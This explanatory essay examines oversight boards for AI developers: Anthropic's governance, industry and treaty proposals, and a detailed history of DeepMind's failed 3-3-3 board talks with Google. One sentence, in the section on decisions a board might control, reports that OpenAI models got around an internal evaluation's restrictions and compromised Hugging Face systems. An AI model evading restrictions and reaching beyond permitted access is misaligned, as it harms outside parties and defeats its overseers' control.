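# Oversight boards for rival AI developers and the obstacles to common safeguards

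## What is an oversight board for AI developers, and what could it stop?

An oversight board for an AI developer is a body that has some formal power over the developer's decisions and includes members the developer does not employ. People inside and outside AI companies have tried to set up such boards since 2015, mostly with frontier labs in mind, the companies that develop AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The usual reason for wanting a board is that a company with a lot of money at stake in a model, and with rivals close behind, is poorly placed to judge alone whether the model is safe.

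### The labs, the countries and the money

At the end of 2026, the three labs leading the debate about oversight are Google DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They compete with Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, a rocket company that also develops AI. All five are American or American-owned.

Besides the United States, China is the country that matters most. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centered AI named the two as the leaders in an Associated Press report, which WSOC-TV ran as *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's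 *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If that estimate is right, customers could download something comparable to an American model before a board that delayed it for six months allowed its release.

Delaying a release is also expensive. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Of that sum, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, an average of roughly $1.3 billion a week. If a board stopped a release, the company would have to keep making these payments while its newest product remained unreleased.

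### Decisions a board might control

The earliest decision is whether to train a model at all. Pretraining is the long, costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that he wanted stronger safeguards first, that no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was still dissatisfied in January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continued in the meantime.

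Once a model exists, the lab's own staff start using it, often well before any customer does, and harm can begin during this internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, as Tom's Hardware describes. A board with authority only over public release would have had no authority to intervene. Amodei's November proposals for federal law address this gap by requiring companies to assess risks before each new training run and before internal use, as well as before a commercial release.

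Most proposals start with the release of new models. The heads of all three leading labs want outsiders to test frontier models before the public gets them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. So far the labs have mostly made release decisions themselves. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that when Amodei and OpenAI's leaders called for tighter rules on 30 November, they cited their companies' voluntary pauses in testing and release. Axios also counts two occasions in the summer of 2026 when US officials, worried about cyberattacks, improvised restrictions or delays on access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's.

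Before approving a sale to a military, a board would have to consider the customer as well as the model. It might think a model safe enough for the public and still refuse to let an army buy it, or allow the sale only for certain uses. Moran (2026) notes in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon earlier in 2026 over military-use agreements.

Pace is the speed at which a lab moves from one generation of models to the next, so it depends on all the lab's other decisions. At Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed over training and deployment, and would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Management made that promise and can revise it. A few weeks earlier, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026),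 in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone. In his view, Anthropic would admit outside evaluators, but other measures had to apply across the industry. The six-week delay does not really contradict this reading, because in September Amodei had written of the benefits of gaining an extra year or two, much longer than one company has so far been willing to delay alone.

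### Owners, directors and votes

Any outside check on a company has to work through company law or around it. Shareholders own the company but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and oversees the most important decisions. Each director has a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally for the company and its shareholders, rather than for themselves or whoever got them the seat.

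This duty complicates safety oversight, because a director who blocks a profitable release to protect strangers may have to explain how that served the shareholders. Anthropic addresses this by being a public benefit corporation, a legal form available in Delaware. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the company warns investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for that purpose. The legal form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but they decide how often to do so.

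Owning a large part of a company also doesn't guarantee control of it, because shares need not carry equal votes. Founders who want to raise money without losing control often keep a special class of shares for themselves. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of Anthropic stock, only one of which the public can buy. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold controlling votes, meaning enough to win however everyone else votes, through a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of the company at its offer price, but neither can outvote the founders.

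An independent member of an oversight board is neither an employee nor a representative of the companies the board oversees. This definition does not specify who chooses the member, who can remove them, or to whom they owe a duty.

### Advising and blocking

An advisory board gives its opinion, perhaps publicly, but management may go ahead regardless. Other boards can block certain decisions, which management cannot lawfully carry out without their consent. The difference is easy to miss in announcements, because both kinds of board may have eminent members and full access to the company's secrets.

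Amodei has proposed embedding independent experts in AI labs, with the same access as employees, to check on site whether each lab follows its own security rules. These assessors would know far more than most outside directors, but they could not forbid a release. His plan gives that power to a regulator.

The power to choose who makes the decisions falls between advice and veto. It can be very strong, but it works slowly.

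### A board inside one company

Anthropic is again the fullest current example. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds one Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' Class F share has the decisive vote on the other three. The trust's power therefore comes from voting rights written into the terms of its share, and its sanction is to remove directors.

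The trust cannot dismiss Amodei, and it does not manage the company from day to day. Trustees who wanted to stop a model would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them and wait for the new ones to act. That might work for a dispute about the company's direction over several years, but it is less obviously suited to a release planned for next week.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, voting together, to overrule the trust. The trust's control of the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee.

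### A body shared by several companies

Competing companies can also set up a body together. The member companies, or a board they agree on, appoint its leaders. Its power comes mainly from contracts in which each member promises to follow the rules and accept the penalties. The body can then fine a member, withdraw a certificate or expel it. A company can leave to avoid paying a fine, but has little reason to if leaving would cost it more.

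A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under the supervision of a government agency. The model that AI companies cite most is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. Expulsion from FINRA is serious because US law requires membership for most brokerage business with the public. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar body for AI, funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Its reviews would be voluntary at first, but companies might later have to meet its rules to reach the market. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies are now planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), so far without federal oversight.

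Amodei would give the decisive power directly to government, through an agency like the one that regulates American aviation. From its first day, the agency could block a model's release. Officials would appoint its staff, its authority would come from statute, and defying it would be illegal. No such agency existed in late November 2026. In *United States*, Tam describes federal policy as largely voluntary, with several bills before Congress that would require audits or create ways to shut down dangerous systems, though none has become law. The states have gone further, mainly by requiring developers to disclose information and submit to checks. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

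Critics of both routes object that the biggest labs may end up writing rules that suit them. These labs already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification, and most start-ups do not. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, quoted by Tom's Hardware, thinks many of the labs' safety worries are sincere but that the labs still have a conflict of interest.

### An arrangement between states

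A company can move its work abroad, and no American statute binds a lab in China, so there is a case for a board created by agreement between governments. Governments appoint the board's members, and its power comes from a treaty and the laws each state passes to carry it out. Enforcement is the weak point, because there is usually no authority above the states that can make one of them comply. The other states can, however, withhold something from a state that breaks the agreement.

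Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed a forum of this sort under American leadership. He compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites under treaty. The forum would certify countries, companies and safety standards, and use access to frontier models and markets as leverage. Presumably that would put much more pressure on a country that depends on American models than on one that builds its own.

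Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. In the meantime, the Ditchley Foundation has published ten principles, with representatives of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia present. One is that humans must always stay in control of the technology. Principles like these may shape a later treaty, but a government or lab can ignore them without breaking any law.

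### Mallaby's inference

The best documented attempt at an oversight board took place inside one company. DeepMind and Google talked for about three years about a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents, but the plan failed. Sebastian Mallaby, who has chronicled the talks, asks what chance many labs in many countries have of agreeing on a safety mechanism if people within a single, unusually willing company could not negotiate one.

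This is an argument from an easier case to a harder one. It depends on a view of why the talks failed, and it assumes that agreement inside a company is the easier case.

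## How did DeepMind's 3-3-3 board proposal come about and fail?

Most of what outsiders know about the talks comes from Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a book about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Mallaby spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The Council, an American think tank, employs Mallaby and promotes the book, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight. A reader's *Book review* on the forum LessWrong also calls the book a very good history of DeepMind.

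Access like this can reveal dates and sums that companies normally keep private, but it also makes the man who lost the negotiation a main source on it. Parmy Olson's reporting for The Wall Street Journal, which described the end of the talks in May 2021, and the statements Google and DeepMind gave journalists at the time provide a partial check on his account.

### The promise made at the sale

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund provided their first funding, paying $1.85 million for a quarter of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million (about $650 million at the time), according to the Observer.

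The founders attached conditions to the sale. Android Authority's *Google to talk AI ethics* reports that Hassabis said Google had to form an internal ethics committee, and that DeepMind refused to allow any military use of its technology. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, says in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. He adds that he was not privy to the details of the negotiations.

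If he is right, the founders gave up some money for oversight when their bargaining position was strongest, because they could still choose another buyer. After the sale, they depended on Google to keep its promise.

It was never clear to the public what the board could do or who sat on it. The Verge Today's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* cites a 2019 report in The Economist that the board would own any AGI DeepMind created. This extraordinary power would matter only once AGI existed, and it would not obviously have let the board delay an ordinary product in 2015.

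In a 2016 interview reposted in *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (pbokelly, 2016), Hassabis described the internal board as a group of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople whose names would probably come out "shortly". He was also trying to convene an external board that several computing companies would share. He said his engineers did not yet need ethics advice when planning experiments, because their work was nowhere near anything worrying. DeepMind did set up a public board for its health projects, including its partnerships with British hospitals. That board first met in June 2016 and had a much easier job, since it reviewed particular projects and had no claim on the technology Google had paid for.

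### The meeting at SpaceX

The safety board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk was then on good enough terms with Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, to have him as a guest that July at his three-day birthday party for family and friends in Napa Valley (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023, *Ego, fear and money*).

Four months after the meeting, Musk helped to launch OpenAI as a research lab to rival DeepMind. Fortune (2015) lists him and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, among its founders. In an email before the launch, Musk told his partners to announce a $1 billion funding commitment, because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever the other donors did not provide, as the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show.

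The host of the safety board's meeting was soon financing a competitor of the lab the board was supposed to oversee. This must have made it harder to persuade Google to show its research to prominent outsiders, especially rich ones with an interest in AI. It also left DeepMind's founders with a promise of oversight but no working board, so they turned to changing the company's structure.

### From a spin-out to a term sheet

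Google was restructuring at the time, and in August 2015 it announced a new parent company, Alphabet, with Page as chief executive. Sundar Pichai would run Google, which kept the search engine, the advertising business and Android. Ventures further from the core business would become separate companies under Alphabet.

Under the new arrangement, DeepMind could leave Google and stay in the group. Don Harrison, the Google executive in charge of acquisitions, proposed spinning DeepMind out as a separate company under Alphabet. It would then have answered to Alphabet instead of to the managers of Google's products. Page had little reason to find this strange, since he was doing the same with other units.

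By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short outline of a deal's main points written before lawyers draft the contract. Term sheets usually do not bind anyone to complete the deal, so Google could still back out. DeepMind wanted the new company to have the 3-3-3 board. If DeepMind's members voted together and Alphabet's did the same, neither side could win a majority without at least two of the independent members.

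Pichai objected that AI was central to Google's products. A spin-out works best when the unit's business has little to do with the parent's, and DeepMind's research was becoming useful all over Google. Its algorithms cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres by 40 percent, according to the Observer, and another project improved battery life on Android phones. An independent DeepMind might have charged Google for work like this or given it lower priority than other research. It might even have refused to hand over a system it thought unsafe, since the board, which Alphabet would not control, was meant to make such refusals possible.

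There was also an objection to the independent members. Further meetings in January 2017 left the dispute unresolved.

### The plan to walk away

Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders planned to leave and start again with $5 billion from outside backers if Google refused. Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. He had been one of OpenAI's first supporters just over a year earlier, so he was evidently willing to back more than one lab.

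The new organisation would have been a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form common among charities and clubs. Instead of shareholders, such a company has members, who each promise to pay a small fixed sum, often £1, towards its debts if it closes. Because the lab would have had no shares, nobody could have bought it as Google had bought DeepMind, and no investors could have pressed for a product launch to raise the value of their stake.

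The same feature made the money harder to raise, because backers would have received no shares. Hoffman's pledge was presumably closer to a gift than an investment, and DeepMind's founders still needed another $4 billion on similar terms. OpenAI, by comparison, had launched with a promise of $1 billion, and its founders were quarrelling over control in 2017.

DeepMind was also becoming expensive to run. It lost £477 million (around $660 million) in 2019, according to The Verge Today. At that rate, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about eighteen months and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. These estimates are rough, because a new lab might have started smaller but would also have had to buy the computing power that DeepMind could get from its parent.

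The more serious weakness was that Google employed the staff and owned the intellectual property, so the founders could resign but could not take DeepMind with them. Each researcher would have had to decide separately whether to give up a secure, well-paid job. Those who left would have had to rebuild their systems without using Google's code, trained models or any patents.

A threat to leave is useful in a negotiation if the other side would lose more by refusing than by agreeing. Google would have suffered if Hassabis and many of his colleagues had left, since much of what it had bought was their ability. But it would have kept everything they had already made, and it could have hired replacements. Agreeing to the spin-out would have meant losing control of both the people and the technology, so Pichai may well have seen a partial walkout as the smaller loss.

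### Aviemore and the $15 billion term sheet

In June 2017, at Aviemore in the Scottish Highlands, DeepMind announced the plan for a split. DeepMind had no final contract at the time, and the negotiations continued into 2018.

The 2018 term sheet offered DeepMind $15 billion over ten years. This was three times the target of the walk-away plan and about 23 times what Google had paid for the company. It averaged $1.5 billion a year, more than double the loss DeepMind reported for 2019. The lab could have grown for a decade on this money without finding a donor or selling a product.

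The figures show that someone on the Alphabet side took the idea seriously enough to discuss its cost, so it is hard to dismiss the whole negotiation as a way of keeping the founders quiet. But DeepMind was asking for a lot. Alphabet would have paid for nearly everything while sharing control with the lab's founders and three outsiders, whereas an ordinary investor who puts in that much money expects to be able to replace the management.

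The deal collapsed after John Giannandrea, who had led Google's work on search and AI, left for Apple in 2018. His departure removed a senior figure in the middle of the negotiation. It may also have made Google less willing to loosen its control over DeepMind, its other large group of AI researchers, but this is a guess. The deal may already have been in trouble and might have failed whoever ran Google's AI.

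### The end of the autonomy talks

Two of the people most important to the plan then left their posts. Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 and became Google's vice president for AI products and AI policy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Mustafa Suleyman*. In December of that year, Page stepped down as head of Alphabet. Pichai, who had objected to the spin-out in 2016, replaced him while continuing to run Google.

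Talks about some form of autonomy nevertheless continued until 2021. On a video call that April, Hassabis told his staff that negotiations for a more independent structure were over, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), a summary of Olson's report. Olson's sources said the founders had wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control the technology they were researching. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind.

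Mallaby's three years and Olson's "yearslong" negotiation are compatible, although they end at different points. The detailed plan for a jointly governed company failed in 2018. In 2021, Hassabis ended the wider effort to get DeepMind some legal independence.

Hassabis also told staff that Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, which Olson described as "staffed mostly by senior Google executives", would review DeepMind's work in future. Google said that Suleyman sat on the council, and DeepMind said that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join. The founders had obtained a promise of a neutral board seven years earlier, but instead got a council on which their former colleague Suleyman represented Google, if anyone.

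DeepMind's public statement was much calmer than Olson's account. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" to support its research, and that it had both operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. The statement is consistent with Olson's account, since it confirms that the two sides discussed other structures but omits who refused them. It uses autonomy in a narrower sense than the founders had. Operational autonomy lets a lab choose its projects and run its own offices as long as the parent allows it, whereas the 3-3-3 board was supposed to limit the parent.

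### Why Google refused

The best-supported explanation for the proposal's failure is the growing commercial value of AI. In Mallaby's account, Pichai raised this as an objection in 2016, and in Olson's, Google gave it as its answer in 2021. Pichai was concerned about the products Google would sell in future, while the 2021 answer concerned money it had already spent. In both cases, Google was unwilling to pay for a technology it considered essential and then share control of it.

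The two accounts are not fully independent. Olson relied on unnamed people familiar with the talks, some of whom may have belonged to the same DeepMind circle that Mallaby drew on. People who have lost a negotiation also tend to blame the other side's greed more than their own mistakes. Google's public version consists mostly of short statements by spokespeople, and a full account from Page or Pichai could change the emphasis.

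Google's later conduct is better evidence because it does not depend on anyone's memory. In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT had set off a race to release AI products, the company merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its research group in California. In the announcement published by Google DeepMind (2023), Hassabis told employees that the change would speed up progress and help them develop more capable systems safely. The merger was the opposite of a spin-out, since it brought the lab closer to Google as AI became more valuable.

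It did so again in August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily management without the title of chief executive, works in California and reports directly to Pichai, according to Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026). Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) links the reorganisation to Google's struggle to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Several engineers told Fortune that they feared for the long-standing "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent. A Google spokesperson disputed this in Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026), saying that London remained central and that DeepMind kept its research autonomy.

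The military condition seems to have weakened too. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google made a deal in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use its technology, and several employees have said publicly that they resigned over it. The deal is hard to reconcile with a refusal to allow any military use, but whether it breaks the 2014 promise depends on the exact wording of that promise and on which systems the Pentagon gets.

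Unclear authority, as well as DeepMind's commercial value, helps to explain why the talks took so long. Pichai had raised his objection by 2016, yet two years later there was a term sheet worth $15 billion. Page headed Alphabet and could approve new companies under it, while Pichai ran the business that would lose DeepMind. As long as both men had a say, the founders could get encouragement from one part of the group while another resisted. Once Pichai ran both companies, the talks ended in a refusal within a year and a half. The timing suggests that divided authority had prolonged talks on a proposal that Google's management did not want, though the delay may have had other causes, including the pandemic.

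The founders' weak alternatives explain why they could not overcome that resistance, but are less convincing as a reason for the resistance itself. If Hoffman and others had put the full $5 billion in a bank account, Google would have had to take the threat more seriously and might have conceded some independent members or a stronger review board. But it would still have owned the technology, and Pichai would still have wanted it for Google's products.

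DeepMind's researchers could probably make a stronger threat now, because rich competitors are much more ready to hire them than in 2017. In one week of June 2026, John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. But researchers who leave one at a time for another company do not create an oversight board, and they have less influence over Google after they leave.

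There is less evidence that personal conflict caused the failure. Disagreements between the people involved may have made compromise harder at many points, and the campaign for independence lost one of its founders when Suleyman left. But he left after the 2018 deal had collapsed, so his departure can at most have made a revival less likely. A book based largely on one participant's recollections is also least reliable about personal conflict, since Suleyman might describe the same quarrels quite differently.

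Chance clearly affected the timing. If Giannandrea had stayed at Google for another six months, the lawyers might have turned the term sheet into a contract. The 3-3-3 board may therefore have come close to existing, and Mallaby's account gives reason to doubt that its failure was inevitable. Still, the plan did not have firm support at the top of the company if one executive's change of job could upset it. Even a signed agreement would have faced strong pressure within a few years, when ChatGPT made DeepMind's work far more valuable to Google than it had been in 2018.

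## Would a 3-3-3 board have bound Google, and whom would its outside members have served?

If Alphabet had signed the deal in 2018, a majority on the nine-member board would have been five votes, so Alphabet would have lost any dispute in which two of the three independent members sided with DeepMind.

### Nine votes

If each company's members had voted as a bloc, their six votes would have cancelled out, and a majority of the three independents would have settled the dispute. Choosing between Alphabet and DeepMind, the independents could have voted in eight ways, and each company would have won in four of them.

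A lot would therefore have depended on who chose the independent members. If Alphabet had put one reliable ally in an independent seat, the board would still have looked balanced, but Alphabet would have needed only one of the other two independents to win a dispute, while DeepMind would have needed both. If those two had decided separately and been equally likely to side with either company, Alphabet would have won three disputes out of four.

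The rule for ties would have mattered too. If one independent was absent and the other two disagreed, the vote would have been four to four. A tie would have blocked a new model if DeepMind needed the board's approval to release it, but would have allowed the release if the board had to pass a motion to stop it.

The board would have protected DeepMind from its owner much better than it protected the public from DeepMind. The three independents would also have been outvoted whenever the two companies agreed, because DeepMind and Alphabet together had six votes. To stop a project that both companies wanted, the independents would have had to win over two of the companies' own members.

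### What an owner could undo

Even a majority of five might not have lasted. Under section 168 of Britain's *Companies Act 2006*, shareholders can remove a director before his term ends by an ordinary resolution, which needs a simple majority of the votes cast. This power overrides any agreement between the company and the director, so shareholders could have removed an independent member even if a letter had promised him five years on the board.

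If Alphabet held most of the voting shares, it could have responded to a five-to-four vote against a release by calling a shareholders' meeting, removing two of the independent directors and putting the question to a friendlier board. The law requires special notice of a resolution to remove a director. According to the explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, the vote must take place at a meeting so that the director can exercise his right to be heard. These requirements would have delayed Alphabet somewhat and probably brought it some bad publicity, but they would not have prevented the removal.

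This assumes that the new DeepMind would have been a British company, that the nine members would have been its legal directors, and that Alphabet would have kept most of the votes. If they had instead formed a separate safety committee, section 168 would not have applied to them. Their position would have depended on the document that created the committee and on who could amend it.

One way to make a board harder to remove is to give certain shares extra votes on a motion to dismiss a director. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, gives the example of a director whose shares carry three votes each, which may be enough to defeat the motion, depending on how many shares he has. DeepMind's founders could have asked for shares like this for the independent directors. They would also have had to protect the extra votes, because otherwise Alphabet could have abolished them and then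 dismissed the directors. British companies can protect such a provision by entrenching it in their articles, the company's constitution, so that changing it takes more than the usual three-quarters majority.

Alternatively, a foundation could have held a special share with the sole right to appoint and remove the independent members, much as Anthropic's trust now elects directors through its Class T share. Alphabet would then have owned nearly all of DeepMind but could not have replaced the members who decided its disputes with the lab.

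Directors with secure seats also need reserved matters, which are decisions that a company may not take without the consent of a named body. For DeepMind, these might have included large training runs, the release of a model, or a sale to an armed force. Management keeps control of anything not on the list. A 2018 list that concentrated on AGI, for instance, might have omitted chatbots. A charter setting out the lab's public purpose could have helped the directors interpret such gaps, but it would have bound Alphabet only if the lawyers had put it into the articles or a contract.

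A contract would also have needed someone to enforce it in court. If Alphabet had made its promises only to DeepMind and could replace DeepMind's directors, it could have chosen the people who decided whether to sue it. A promise to an independent foundation with its own money for lawyers would have been safer. Even then, a judge might have awarded damages instead of restoring the board, and Alphabet could have afforded large damages.

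DeepMind's budget was perhaps the most important thing to secure, because a board that won every vote would still have had little to oversee if Alphabet could stop paying after a quarrel. The published record does not show which of these protections, if any, the two sides had agreed on. The nine seats would not have bound Alphabet without them. A special share, a list of reserved matters and guaranteed funding would have made overruling the board slow, public and expensive, which is probably as much as any private arrangement can achieve against a determined owner.

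### The hospital panel

In Mallaby's account, Google also objected that eminent outsiders would put their own reputations ahead of the company's interests. They would certainly have had an incentive to do so, because they would share the blame for approving a model that later caused harm but would lose no profit by blocking a harmless one. Mallaby supports the objection with a case from DeepMind's health business and another from Google itself.

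DeepMind Health worked with British hospitals, mainly on Streams, a phone app that alerts doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury. Its outside reviewers had unusual freedom, as they signed no non-disclosure agreements and could speak freely to the press, according to the first report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on experts they chose, and asked only for an annual report. Suleyman wrote in the same document that he had wanted angry, critical people "to yell at us", though DeepMind's lawyers had needed some convincing to do without non-disclosure agreements. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society, quoted by the Science Media Centre, thought other companies that handle sensitive data should copy the arrangement.

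The second report, in June 2018, caused the trouble for Google. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) asked how far DeepMind Health could resist if Alphabet told it to do something it had promised not to do, and what a new chief executive could change. Mallaby quotes only part of the key sentence. In the full sentence, the panel acknowledged that DeepMind Health would still have to obey the law, then asked of its commitments to go beyond the law, "could this all be ended?" The panel advised DeepMind Health to entrench its separation from both Alphabet and DeepMind.

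An executive in California could easily have read this as ingratitude, since DeepMind had paid for the panel and the panel was publicly telling people to worry about DeepMind's owner. Mallaby also suggests that the reviewers were raising an old problem because DeepMind had long since made its hospital contracts safe. He is mostly right about the contracts. A legal audit concluded that the Royal Free, the London hospital trust that first used Streams, was using the app lawfully. But the auditors also recommended improvements, three of which concerned DeepMind Health, as King (2018) notes in *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams*. In any case, the panel was asking whether DeepMind Health's promises would hold if its owner changed its mind, and the hospital contracts dealt with only part of that concern.

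The rest of the report doesn't read like the work of people who were mainly seeking attention. The reviewers wrote that they did not believe DeepMind Health had a hidden profit motive, but warned that the public would suspect one until the company explained its business model. They said its work with patients had radically improved and saw no need to repeat the previous year's security audit. They declined to judge how well Streams worked until a formal evaluation was available. They also raised issues that were unlikely to attract much attention. They considered whether staff could use the app in surgical gloves, and objected that DeepMind was paying patient advisers in Marks & Spencer vouchers instead of cash, which put the poorest at a disadvantage.

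The panel's members were unpaid at first. In 2018 they agreed to an honorarium of £6,157 a year each, with more for the chair, because the workload was growing. DeepMind kept the final say over new appointments and asked for at least five working days' notice before the reviewers published anything outside the annual report. These terms gave DeepMind some influence over the panel, which makes it harder to portray the members as outsiders beyond anyone's control.

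The best reply to Google's objection is that an independent panel is meant to criticize in public. Suleyman had recruited people whom patients and doctors respected, and their approval was valuable because they had reputations to lose. Reviewers who kept quiet to spare Google embarrassment would have been no use to the hospitals. DeepMind said much the same in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018), where it welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" and promised to work on its recommendations.

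Five months later, on 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented the move as a way to bring the app to far more patients. The move also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, DeepMind said the panel focused on Britain and was unlikely to suit an international business.

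The explanation is partly reasonable, since a British panel would have been an odd choice to oversee hospitals in other countries, but DeepMind and Google could have enlarged the panel or appointed another before closing it. The reviewers had asked whether the owner could end DeepMind Health's voluntary commitments, and the panel was one of those commitments. Britain's data protection regulator said it expected the measures from its audits to stay in place, and its legal powers did not depend on Google's goodwill.

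The panel is an imperfect guide to how the 3-3-3 board would have behaved, because its members could publish but had no vote. If the independents on the 3-3-3 board had been company directors, they would have had votes and a duty to keep the company's secrets, so Google would have had less reason to fear hostile press interviews and more reason to fear losing board votes. They would have owed their loyalty to the new DeepMind company, not to Alphabet, the founders or the public. The lawyers would have had to write a public purpose into the company's constitution to make these directors serve the public as well.

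### Nine days in 2019

Google tried an outside council of its own the following spring. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), published on 26 March, named eight members who would discuss difficult subjects such as facial recognition. They included William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Luciano Floridi, a philosopher; Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company; and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google planned to hold four meetings that year, starting in April, and to publish a summary of the discussions.

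The council lasted nine days. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, resigned on 30 March, saying it was not the right forum for him to work on AI ethics. Two days later thousands of Google employees were circulating a petition to remove James over her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* in Becker's Hospital Review. On 4 April Google closed the council, saying the group could not work as intended "in the current environment", and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

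Mallaby's account suggests that several members walked out, which would support Google's view that outsiders protect themselves first. But KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* reports that only one of the eight left. That member, Acquisti, may well have been protecting his reputation, but most of the pressure came from Google's staff and was about a member Google had chosen. The other members barely had time to pursue any interest, selfish or not.

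The episode is better evidence of how hard it is to choose independent members whom everyone accepts. A 3-3-3 board would have had the same difficulty with only three outside seats and much more at stake, because each outside member could have decided whether Alphabet got its way. After little more than a week of protest, Google gave up on a council that could only advise. It is hard to imagine the company defending a board that could overrule it unless a contract required it to.

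### A seat at the table

In Mallaby's account, Hassabis now thinks that "trustless" structures fail and that a seat at the table works better. The word comes from cryptocurrency, where it describes systems meant to work between people who have no reason to trust one another. The 3-3-3 board was trustless in this sense because it was supposed to restrain Alphabet even if Alphabet's managers no longer cared about the promises made in 2014.

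Hassabis's view has some merit. No lawyer in 2018 could have written reserved matters for products that nobody had yet imagined, and a parent company that resents a board will look for ways around it. A trusted executive can object without calling a vote, before the company has spent much on a project. Hassabis doesn't reject formal rules everywhere, since in July 2026 he proposed an industry standards body under government supervision. But he reached his view after losing the negotiation, while working for the company that had refused him, so later events are better evidence than his opinion.

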